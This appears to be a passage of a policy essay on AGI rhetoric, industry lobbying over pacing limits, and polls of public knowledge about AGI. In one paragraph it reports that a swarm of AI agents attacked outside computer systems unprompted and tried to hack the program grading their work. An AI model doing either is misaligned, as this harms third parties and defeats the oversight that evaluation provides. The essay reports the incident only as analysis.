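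On this reasoning, a company should prefer laws about AGI, because they leave the company better off if AGI never comes, and nobody can say which kind of law would suit the company if AGI does come. Loi and colleagues similarly argue that long-term risks don't threaten profits, because either AI stays under control and profits continue, or it doesn't and profits no longer matter.

Both versions leave out what a law would cost companies before anyone knows whether AGI will arrive. A cap on the computing power used in training would cost them money from the day it took effect, even if AGI proved impossible. California's vetoed bill on catastrophic risk, SB 1047, would also have imposed costs immediately, and OpenAI, Google and Meta fought it. If they had seen such laws as a harmless distraction from copyright and discrimination, they would have had a reason to support the bill.

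Companies might still like talk about AGI that never leads to legislation, but a company that keeps warning of disaster can't be sure that worried legislators will do nothing.

Another objection, from a commenter on *AGI Hype*, was that AGI predictions aren't false just because they serve Sam Altman's interests, and that policies designed for a world without AGI could be a serious mistake if it arrives. The author agreed that AGI might be close but wanted governments to judge this from research across the whole field rather than from what companies say.

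### What researchers think about AGI

Critics who say AGI is far off often cite a March 2025 survey of 475 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Of those surveyed, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Salvaggio used this figure to argue that most researchers don't believe AGI is imminent.

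The question was about a method, not a date. A researcher could think that scaling alone would fail and still expect someone to find the missing idea within five years. Salvaggio also cites the 77% who preferred AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over the direct pursuit of AGI. But that is a view about priorities, and someone who expected AGI the following year could share it.

The survey is also out of date because it predates most of the advances of 2025 and 2026, including AI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI.

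Current approaches have changed too. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, a second stage of training in which they reward a model for good results on tasks such as writing code. The researchers who answered "unlikely" may have been right about the methods they had in mind, but their answers are poor evidence of how close AGI is now.

### The dismissal argument

AI safety advocates argue that talk of AGI can hurt the industry by drawing attention to the danger. If people believed that companies might soon build AI that nobody could control, many would want governments to restrict or stop those companies, which would be very expensive for the industry. Companies therefore benefit when officials think of AGI as science fiction, and they have a reason to encourage that view. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI accuses them of lobbying to slow public awareness of the extinction risk.

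The weakest step in the argument is the one from believing in AGI to restricting it, because people who take AGI seriously may decide to build it first. The AI Now Institute notes that both the Biden and Trump administrations responded to the prospect of AGI by helping American companies race towards it. Similarly, when OpenAI's founders set up an organisation to build human-level AI in 2015, they announced that it could do society enormous damage.

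An official will want limits on AGI only if they believe that it would be powerful and dangerous, and that limits could hold back rivals, including those in China. An official who believes only that it would be powerful has a reason to subsidise it. According to Kinnard, President Trump said in September that AI would be bigger than the industrial revolution and that he would never stifle its growth.

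The distraction and dismissal arguments therefore conflict less than they seem to. A company could want people to believe both that its AI will soon be astonishingly powerful, which attracts money, and that it will be safe, which discourages regulation. The arguments differ mainly on whether warnings of catastrophe help the company that issues them.

### Comparing the arguments with what companies do

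| What companies might do | Distraction argument | Dismissal argument | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote AI's future power | Yes | Only if they also call it safe | Nearly all do |
| Warn of catastrophe | Yes, because it makes AI look powerful | No | They are divided |
| Accept binding rules on catastrophic risk | Yes, in place of rules on current products | No | Most fought SB 1047, while Anthropic now wants a federal law |
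| Avoid discussing current harms | Yes | No clear prediction | OpenAI discusses several |

In June 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a public policy agenda that opens with its mission to make AGI benefit everyone, but also has sections on young people's safety, deepfakes, jobs, education and energy. These sections are evidence against the argument that the industry uses talk of AGI to distract people from present-day problems. The evidence is only modest, because none of the agenda's headings mentions copyright or the concentration of power, two of the subjects that *AGI Hype* accuses the industry of avoiding, and because a company can discuss a harm at length and still oppose every binding rule about it.

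Most of the large AI developers opposed California's SB 1047, which dealt with catastrophic risks, and xAI sued over Colorado's law on discrimination by AI. A simple explanation for both is that companies usually oppose binding rules, whether the rules address catastrophe or discrimination.

### The split of September 2026

In his essay, Amodei called for leading companies to slow down and gave two reasons. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, perhaps faster than people can learn to control it. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program grading their work. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

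Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, but *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia did not. Zuckerberg argued that companies already have a strong incentive to make AI safe, because customers won't use agents that don't follow their instructions. He said Meta had delayed its agent, Muse, over safety and security concerns without first asking competitors to do the same.

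Zuckerberg's point works well for faults that customers notice, but less well when AI harms someone else. In the Hugging Face incident, the people whose systems the agents attacked weren't the developer's customers, so they couldn't punish it by buying from a competitor.

Huang said the same day that a company with an unsafe product should pause and fix it, but that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can". A few days later, Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, reported that Huang had told CBS there was no chance of AI ending the world by 2030. In August he had said AI companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two views are compatible, but zero is a remarkably confident estimate for a risk that leading developers say they take seriously.

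At the White House later that month, Huang pressed Amodei about his warnings and led the push to rename AI "super intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House*). He has also praised Trump for seeing through the people who predict doom (PC Gamer, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang tells Trump the president 'saw through' AI doomsaying*). We would expect a company that sells the chips and would lose sales in a slowdown to promote a grander name for AI and deny that it is dangerous.

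Commercial interest explains the other leaders less well. Musk's and Zuckerberg's companies both compete with Anthropic, but Musk welcomed the call to slow down and Zuckerberg rejected it. Amodei's motives are the hardest to interpret. He published his warning while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the sale broke records two months later. Perhaps the warning worked as advertising, which would fit the distraction argument. Alternatively, investors may have ignored it or assumed that no government would act on it.

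### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's objections

In late November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, urged companies to agree on limits to AI development, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

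A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. If it gives the correct piece a probability of one quarter each time, its perplexity is 4. At one half, the perplexity is 2, and perfect prediction would make it 1. More generally:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. The average inside the brackets is the model's "loss", which falls as its predictions improve. A limit would therefore be a number that the model's loss must not fall below until the company had met the safety condition.

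On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman set out OpenAI's argument that competition between companies and between countries gives good reasons to build more capable AI, but that people also need to keep control of their own future. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to put safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

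OpenAI proposed "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence exceeds people, and said companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The education writer Stephen Downes called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Neither principle sets a level or says who would enforce it, so a company could agree to both without changing what it does. The principles would be much stronger if companies attached numbers to them and let an outsider decide whether the safeguards were good enough.

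Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures, offered to work on shared measures and called loss "an excellent research tool". But he argued that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

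Suppose two companies have models with the same perplexity, just short of a limit on pretraining loss. One releases its model after light further training. The other spends a year on reinforcement learning and produces a model that can do most of an AI researcher's job. The limit would treat them alike, because companies measure pretraining loss before reinforcement learning begins. It would also give both companies a reason to move computing power from pretraining to later training, which it doesn't cover.

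This objection is sound whatever Anthropic's motives are. It supports adding other measures, and Pachocki had already said that loss should be only one of several.

### Candour or agenda-setting?

Some of these statements disadvantage the companies that make them, which is a reason to think they are sincere. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that publishing OpenAI's figures gives competitors a clearer idea of where it stands. Kinnard reported that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the White House lunch. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access, without waiting for other companies to do the same.

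Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic. Karpf points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay going public, and doubts that outside evaluators working inside a company would stay independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators place in banks, but those supervisors have the government's power behind them. Evaluators at Anthropic would sit beside people who earn far more than they do, and Karpf expects many to apply for jobs there. If the company's backers paid them as much as the staff, they would have a different reason to be lenient.

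Whether a slowdown benefits the leading company depends on how the slowdown is designed. Suppose company A is six months ahead of company B. If a rule halves the speed of both, B needs a year to reach A's current level, so A's lead in time doubles. But if a rule makes everyone stop at a fixed level until they can show it is safe to continue, B catches up while A waits. The leader should therefore prefer a rule that slows everyone down, while its rivals should prefer one that stops everyone at the same level.

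Karpf thinks Anthropic is winning the race and OpenAI is behind. Anthropic's Amodei favours speed limits and wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". OpenAI proposed thresholds. Each position fits the company's self-interest, although both companies may also believe in their plans. The proposals differ less in practice because either could include both kinds of limit.

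Other parts of Amodei's plan are harder to explain as self-interest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking only to protect itself would have asked for the opposite on both points. Karpf wrote before Amodei's essay appeared.

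Candid proposals can still set the agenda. In his essays, Amodei compares ways of slowing AI development but rules out stopping it, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that its benefits are large, and that companies can build it safely. He also thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones available then. He compares studying those weak models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

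These are serious arguments, but they come from someone whose company would lose most of its value if a government stopped AI development. If legislators spend 2027 choosing between Anthropic's speed limit and OpenAI's thresholds, they may never properly consider a ban. This would be agenda-setting in Lukes's sense even if Amodei and Altman believed what they wrote.

Mowshowitz makes a related complaint from the safety side. Anthropic says it has to be near the front of the race to raise the industry's standards, but being there also makes others race harder. He considers the standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks this is a bad trade. He still agrees with Amodei on state laws and liability.

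### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other concerns?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich, tests the claim that talk of AGI distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, in the United States and the UK, and registered their plans in advance. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits, and then reported how worried they were about different risks.

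The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants were much more worried about these immediate harms than about catastrophe.

The experiments are good evidence that ordinary people don't have a fixed amount of worry, so they can become more concerned about extinction without becoming less concerned about bias. They are weaker evidence about legislatures, because a survey respondent can be very worried about five things at once, but a committee with time for ten hearings has to drop one on discrimination to add one on AGI. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, while critics such as Loi and colleagues are worried about years of influence on officials and donors.

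### How much attention legislators pay to AGI

By the middle of 2026, 40 current members of the US Congress, about 7% of the 535, had publicly discussed AGI or the loss of human control over AI, according to a tracker kept by the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. The tracker leaves out members who have discussed the subject only in private, and it doesn't measure how often members mention it, how worried they are or whether they want limits.

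The number was about five members of Congress in early 2023 and took about 40 months to reach 40, so it doubled about every 13 months on average. Some advocates say that it doubles every five and a half months, but at that rate over the whole period, it would have passed 700, which is more members than Congress has. Growth may have sped up recently, and the total has probably risen since September, when several of the industry's own leaders began calling for caution.

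International discussions look similar. About 7% of the 1,534 submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance mentioned loss of control over AI, and fewer than 1% mentioned extinction, according to a search by advocates who want more attention to these risks. The search used exact phrases, so it may have missed submissions that worded these ideas differently.

These figures make it hard to believe that AGI has pushed other subjects out of Congress or the UN. They are less relevant to the White House, where a few people make the decisions. The dismissal argument also predicts low attention, but members might pay AGI little attention because they are busy or think the idea far-fetched, so the count doesn't show that companies kept them from discussing it.

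Some of the members of Congress most concerned about AGI also work on present harms. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers submit advanced models for testing before release, including tests for loss of control. A month later they introduced a bill to keep AI companion chatbots away from children. This is an example of only two senators, but their concern about AGI evidently didn't stop them from working on a more immediate problem.

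## What the public knows about AGI

The distraction and dismissal arguments both depend on what people believe about AGI. Surveys can partly measure this, but the results depend on what counts as knowing about AGI. Someone may expect machines to outthink humans within five years without ever having heard the term, or know what the abbreviation stands for without knowing that companies are trying to build it.

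Pollsters often ask about AI but rarely about AGI. In August 2025, Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a database of survey questions, contained 161 questions about general feelings towards AI and 37 about how well people knew or understood it. Only three questions, all asked in the same country, were about how likely AGI or superintelligence was. Researchers therefore often have to infer what people know about AGI from their answers to other questions.

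### Having heard the term

Almost everyone in the UK and the United States has heard of AI. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports that 96% of 5,119 US adults surveyed in February 2026 had heard or read at least a little about AI. The share who had heard a lot rose from 26% in 2022 to 48%. In the UK, 97% of adults were at least aware of AI in the 2025/26 public engagement survey by DSIT, the government's science and technology department.

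Awareness of AI varies widely between countries. Across the 25 countries in Pew Research Center's *AI awareness around the world* (2025), a median of 34% of adults had heard a lot about AI and 14% had heard nothing. In Japan 53% had heard a lot, compared with 12% in Kenya.

In the United States this basic awareness may be levelling off. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked people twice in 2026 how much they had heard, read or seen about AI. In February and March, 78% of 1,330 adults said at least a moderate amount. In June and July, 76% of 1,320 did, so awareness had not measurably changed in four months. Over a longer period, however, Gallup (2026) found that familiarity with AI had risen in every age group.

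The best figure on public awareness of AGI comes from an old survey, Morning Consult's *Most of the Public Believes Artificial Intelligence Tools Can Achieve Singularity*, which polled 2,203 US adults in April 2023. About three in five had seen, heard or read at least something about AGI. Two in five were aware of the "singularity", which Morning Consult defined as the point at which AGI exceeds human intelligence. Elon Musk and others had just called for a pause in training the most powerful models, so the subject was in the news.

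The figure of three in five was probably too high for 2023. Two-thirds of the same people had never used an AI tool, and "artificial general intelligence" may sound familiar to anyone who has heard of artificial intelligence. People also claim to know about things that don't exist. In an American study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act", and about a third gave an opinion on it.

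A pollster can correct for bluffing by including an invented term. Suppose 60% of people claim to have heard of AGI, and 20% claim to have heard of "artificial lateral intelligence", which is not a real term. If people who don't know AGI also bluff 20% of the time, and *t* is the share who really have heard of it, then

0.60 = *t* + 0.20 × (1 − *t*)

This gives *t* = 0.50, so half the public would have heard of AGI rather than three in five. The real rate of bluffing could be higher or lower. The share who have heard of AGI has probably risen since 2023, after more than three years of news about it.

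### Saying what it means

The blogger nablatheta bet friends that half the people at NeurIPS, the largest conference of AI researchers, wouldn't know what AGI stands for. In late 2024, nablatheta asked 38 people in the conference hall, and 63% got it right, according to *My hobby*. Wrong answers included "artificial generative intelligence" and "Amazon general intelligence".

With so few people, the margin of error is large. The usual formula for a 95% margin, where *p* is the share who answered correctly and *n* is the number of people, gives

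1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 1.96 × √(0.63 × 0.37/38) ≈ 0.15

The true share could therefore be from about 48% to 78%, a range that just includes nablatheta's guess of half. The formula also assumes a random sample of everyone at the conference, which an interviewer walking around a hall won't get. The blogger repeated the survey at the 2025 conference with 115 people, which reduced the margin of error to about nine points.

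Even at the top of the range, more than a fifth of the people at an AI research conference couldn't say what AGI stands for, though they surely knew something about AI. Knowing what it stands for mostly shows that someone has spent time around people who use the term. It would be a poor test of public understanding, because many people who understand the idea would fail and anyone could pass by memorising the words.

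According to nablatheta, informal questions to strangers in the street suggested that almost no ordinary Americans know what AGI stands for. That may be too pessimistic, but many people don't know even the jargon for products they use. On 7 April 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 Americans what "LLM" stands for in connection with ChatGPT and Claude, and told them not to look it up. Only 34% chose "large language model", and 48% weren't sure. The share who answered correctly was 41% among people who use AI every day, 60% among Generation Z and 18% among baby boomers.

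Pollsters usually ask people to rate their own knowledge, though asking them to explain AGI would be a fairer test than asking what the abbreviation stands for. In August 2025, 62% of the 1,128 US adults in a YouGov survey said they understood at least a fair amount about what AI is. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 45% of Americans felt they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI in March 2026, compared with 47% in April 2025. These figures don't show whether people judged their own knowledge correctly.

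### A test of what AI can do

In one large survey that checked people's answers, the polling firm Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 US adults when, if ever, AI would be able to do each of 16 things. The firm ran the survey online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, and describes the method in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published the results in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

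On this test, 24% of people got at least 12 answers right, 61% got between 8 and 11, and 15% got 7 or fewer. If a correct answer only required knowing whether AI could already do something, people guessing at random would average 8. About 4% of them would get at least 12 right, 56% between 8 and 11, and 40% would get 7 or fewer. By that comparison, the public knew something, but not a lot.

People did well on questions about everyday uses of AI, such as film recommendations, and worse on questions about the abilities that worry safety researchers. Just under half answered correctly when asked whether AI can deceive humans, and fewer did when asked whether it can act to prevent people from shutting it down. These two questions are more relevant to the debate about AGI than knowledge of the abbreviation is.

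Self-assessment was a weak guide to people's scores. Among high scorers, 35% claimed a working knowledge of AI, but so did 24% of low scorers. The answer key also has problems. It listed AI as unable to feel genuine emotions, which nobody can prove, and unable to run a successful company, which may soon change.

### Knowing that companies are building it

Knowing that companies are trying to build AGI matters most for the claim about vested interests, because people who don't know this can't object to it. Surveys have measured this kind of knowledge least.

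The Future of Life Institute's survey doesn't show what the public already knew about AGI, because it explained the idea before asking about it. It described "expert-level AI" as a system that performs as well as skilled humans across a wide range of tasks, and said that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were working on it. Its description of "superhuman AI" also named OpenAI and Meta. After reading these descriptions, 75% of respondents expected someone to develop expert-level AI, but they might not have known beforehand that anyone was trying.

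How well people know the AI industry's leaders hints at how much they know about AGI. In online polls that nablatheta paid for, 91% of Americans knew who Elon Musk was, but only 36% could identify Sam Altman as an entrepreneur. Just 7% knew of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who warns that AI could escape human control. Musk's company xAI is trying to build AGI, but many people know him for cars and rockets. The polling company's terms prevented nablatheta from naming it, so outsiders can't check how good the samples were.

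Nearly all Americans have an opinion about the leaders of AI companies, whether or not they can name them. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in these leaders and 24% had at least some, leaving about 2% without an opinion.

Many people may have learned what the companies are trying to do from the warnings of September 2026, when executives were in the news calling for a slowdown. A pollster could find out by asking, before describing AGI, "As far as you know, is any company trying to build AI that can do most intellectual work as well as skilled people?" The pollster could then ask anyone who said yes to name one.

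### When people expect it

Many people expect AGI soon once someone has described it to them. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 49% thought developers would produce expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five. British adults were more cautious. In polling cited by the Center for Data Innovation (2024), 47% thought AI might match human intelligence before 2040, almost the same as a year earlier (49%).

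Small changes in the question can produce very different results. In mid-2025, nablatheta's polls gave Americans a description of superhuman AI and asked whether it would ever be possible. Only 25% thought so, and about half a year later the share was 35%. Between those two polls, the Future of Life Institute's survey found that 67% expected someone to develop superhuman AI. People who expect it to be developed must also think it is possible, so the figures can't all describe what the public thinks.

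The difference probably comes from what people read and answered first. The institute's participants had read a list of things superhuman AI might do, learned that large companies intended to build it, and rated reasons for and against. After that, someone who had never considered the question could easily conclude that superhuman AI must be coming. People may also have treated "Is it possible?" as a question about science and "How will it be developed?" as a question about business.

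But descriptions don't fully determine people's opinions. The institute also told people that many researchers say superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Bryson Gillette reports that few people agreed the transition would be quick.

### How the public's dates compare with experts'

The public has usually expected human-level AI sooner than researchers have. *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes a study by the computer scientist Toby Walsh. The median AI expert in that study gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061, and the median non-expert by 2039. In GovAI's own 2018 survey of Americans, the median person gave a 54% chance by 2028. People with computer science or engineering degrees gave somewhat later dates than other people, but still earlier than AI researchers did.

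The gap between public and expert forecasts looked even wider in 2023. Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues at the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to digital minds, reported that Americans' median forecast was two years until AGI. That year Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. PYMNTS based the headline *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* on that result.

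Experts are sensitive to wording too. Grace and colleagues asked researchers when machines would be able to take over human work, and the researchers' date was 2047 for every task but 2116 for every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should have been close. The date for tasks had also moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year, and the researchers answered before the advances of 2025 and 2026.

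Expert forecasts have therefore been moving towards the public's. That makes the public's early dates look less naive, but it doesn't show that people understood AGI. The forecast of AGI by 2025 was wrong by METR's standard, which requires expert-level work on projects that last months. Someone could also get a date right after watching science fiction films without knowing how companies build AI or what might go wrong.

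### Thinking that AGI already exists

Some people make the opposite mistake and assume that AGI is already here. In Morning Consult's 2023 survey, seven in ten adults and 83% of weekly users believed the AI tools of the time were capable of achieving AGI. About two in three weekly users also thought existing tools were capable of sentience, the ability to perceive and feel things.

"Capable of achieving" is ambiguous. It could mean that ChatGPT was AGI in 2023 or that it might become AGI, and only the first would be a clear mistake. The Future of Life Institute's question was better because it offered "already exists" as an answer. The headline figure of 49% for AGI within two years is harder to interpret, since the institute doesn't explain in its summary whether this includes people who chose "already exists".

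A more concrete approach is to ask about particular kinds of work. In another 2025 survey, YouGov asked how AI compared with people who do each task professionally:

| Task | AI is better | About equal | AI is worse | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 42% | 23% | 22% | 12% |
| Creating software | 29% | 24% | 27% | 20% |
| Scientific research | 24% | 20% | 39% | 17% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 20% | 21% | 43% | 17% |
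| Driving cars | 16% | 15% | 54% | 14% |

Only 11% thought AI was better than professionals at conducting therapy, so very few people can have thought it was better at everything. Few people in 2025 therefore probably believed that AGI in the full sense already existed, even though a large minority thought AI had overtaken people in some fields.

Answers like these also go out of date quickly. Someone who thought in 2025 that AI was worse than professionals at research may not have heard about its later results, such as the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. Poll questions can be out of date too. YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (21 November 2026) asked whether AI "will be able to" solve problems that the best human mathematicians can't, although AI had already done so.

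Whether AGI already exists depends on the definition. Current models do not meet METR's standard, but someone who means "a machine I can ask about anything" has some grounds for saying that it does. The answer still matters for policy, because people who think today's chatbots are AGI may find warnings about AGI puzzling when nothing terrible has happened to them while using one.

### Mentioning it without a prompt

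People may recognise an idea on a questionnaire but never think of it otherwise. Pew's February 2026 survey asked Americans which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer (29%), followed by robots and science fiction (8%), images and videos (7%), and generative AI and language models (6%). Pew lists every category that at least 3% of people mentioned, and neither AGI nor superintelligence is among them.

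This is weak evidence of ignorance. The question asked for a technology, and even someone who works on AGI might think of ChatGPT first. Some people who mentioned *The Terminator* may have had something like superintelligence in mind without using the word.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers to humanity, has the longest series of answers to an open question. It asks people to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, and counts anyone who mentions AI, robots or computers as aware of the risk. It recruits 300 US adults each time through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Otto, who wrote up the results for the group, reports four of them:

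| Survey | Named AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| 2025 | 24% |

With 300 people, the margin of error is about three points for the first figure and five for the last. The overall rise is therefore too large to be due to chance, though the step from 12% to 15% could easily be.

Otto calls this "a rough measurement method". Some participants don't take the questions seriously, and some contradict themselves. Otto doesn't consider the 24% very meaningful on its own. The upward trend is more believable, because the same faults should affect every survey. But Prolific also recruits people to help train AI models, so its users may hear more about AI than they did in 2022, and more than other Americans do.

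The question measures fear as well as knowledge. Someone who knows all about AGI would count as unaware if they considered it less dangerous than nuclear war, an asteroid and a pandemic.

An estimated 9% of British adults would name AI in response to a similar open question, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons. Far more people express concern when asked about AI directly. In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% of 1,287 UK adults were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity.

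The American figures vary just as widely. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters. The Future of Life Institute cites a YouGov poll from March 2025. Set beside the results from Otto and Quinnipiac, they show how much depends on the task:

| What Americans had to do | When | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Name AI, unprompted, as a likely cause of extinction | 2025 | 24% |
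| Agree that AI is likely to make humanity extinct | May–June 2026 (Jain) | 27% |
| Express concern that AI could end the human race | March 2025 (YouGov) | 37% |
| Express concern that future AI could threaten human survival | September 2026 (Quinnipiac) | 73% |

Some of the difference may be a real change between 2025 and 2026. But people need only be slightly worried to say they are "somewhat concerned" about something that could "potentially" happen, as 35% did in Quinnipiac's poll. Campaigners can quote 73% to show that the public is worried, or 24% when seeking money to raise awareness.

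Longer answers reveal more about what people have in mind. When YouGov had an AI interviewer talk to people in the UK in 2026, 32% brought up misuse and harms such as fraud and deepfakes. In the United States, Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026) recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults that spring. These methods avoid suggesting answers to people, but someone still has to decide whether a remark about robots taking over is about AGI.

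### Polls after the warnings of September 2026

Public concern was high after industry leaders began calling for a slowdown. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported on 16 September that about two-thirds of people saw at least a moderate risk of this. Two days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In October, Ortutay and Sanders' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% of US adults held this view in a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago.

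These polls measured worry about AI, not knowledge of AGI. When Quinnipiac asked Americans whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about AI agents doing so by themselves, 52% chose humans and 33% chose AI agents. Many people who fear AI may therefore mainly fear the criminals, governments or companies that use it.

The polls also don't show how much the warnings changed public opinion. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. Three-quarters of British adults were already concerned about AI as a threat to humanity in December 2025, nine months before the warnings. But YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in the UK in September.

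In the United States, worry about AI has grown mostly among liberals. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI might end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was 44% among conservatives. If people had simply been learning more about AI, we might expect both groups to move in the same direction. Liberals may instead be reacting to a president who opposes slowing AI down, or conservatives may have heard the same warnings and trusted them less.

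### Who answers the surveys

A survey's sampling method can affect its results as much as the wording of its questions. Pew and Annenberg use probability panels, which recruit members by inviting people chosen at random. Many cheaper polls use opt-in panels, whose members sign up themselves, usually for small payments.

Pollsters weight both kinds of sample so that groups such as young men or graduates count in proportion to their share of the population. But weighting for age and education doesn't correct for how much time people spend online, and Pew's 25-country survey found that people who are online almost constantly are more likely to have heard a lot about AI. An opt-in panel may therefore overstate what the public knows.

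Opt-in panels may also attract people who click through questions for the money. In a 2022 experiment, Pew asked members of such panels whether they were licensed to operate a type of nuclear submarine, and 12% of those under 30 said yes. Answers like these could account for most of a result such as "7% of Americans know who Geoffrey Hinton is".

Published margins of error don't cover such problems. Bryson Gillette gives a margin of 2.2 points for its 2,000 people, which is the margin for a perfectly random sample with no weighting. Annenberg's margin accounts for weighting, which makes a sample less precise because some people's answers count for more than others'. Annenberg estimates that its weighted summer sample of 1,320 people was as informative as an unweighted sample of about 790, so it reports a margin of 3.5 points instead of 2.7. If weighting had the same proportional effect on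 Bryson Gillette's margin, that margin would be about 2.8 points.

People's answers also change from one survey to the next. Annenberg asked the same 1,241 people in both of its 2026 waves how much they had heard about AI. The correlation between their two answers was 0.56, so the earlier answers account for only about a third of the variation in the later ones.

Much of the change in people's answers was probably noise, with people unsure whether they had heard "a lot" or "a moderate amount" about AI. Some will have heard more by the summer, but the average hardly moved, so about as many people must have moved down the scale as up, even though it is hard to have heard less about something than you had four months earlier. Answers about AGI are unlikely to be more stable.

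Comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare, according to Our World in Data, which cites a YouGov question on whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence as one of the few exceptions. Pollsters could better measure what people know about AGI by asking questions in a fixed order, so that none gave away the answer to another. They would first ask what people think AI companies are trying to build, then whether respondents recognize the term AGI and an invented term, and then whether any company is working on AGI. They would describe AGI only after those questions, and then ask when, if ever, people expect it. Pew and Annenberg already run panels that could answer these questions every year.

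## Whether low public attention helps organised interests

Most people know little about AGI, and AI companies spend heavily on politics, but neither necessarily causes the other. Companies may find it easier to get the policies they want because few voters are paying attention. They may also be causing that inattention, but this is a more serious charge and needs different evidence.

### Quiet politics

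The best-known theory of how attention affects business influence comes from the political scientist Pepper Culpepper. Culpepper (2012) wrote in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", and calls policymaking on issues few voters care about "quiet politics".

A politician wins few votes by mastering a technical subject that voters ignore. Managers of large firms already know the subject well, so legislators and journalists defer to them, and governments put them on the committees that draft the rules. Culpepper thinks this deference and skilled lobbying matter more than campaign donations. If that is right, the $79 million that AI super PACs spent on congressional races may have less influence than the meetings where company engineers explain thresholds to officials.

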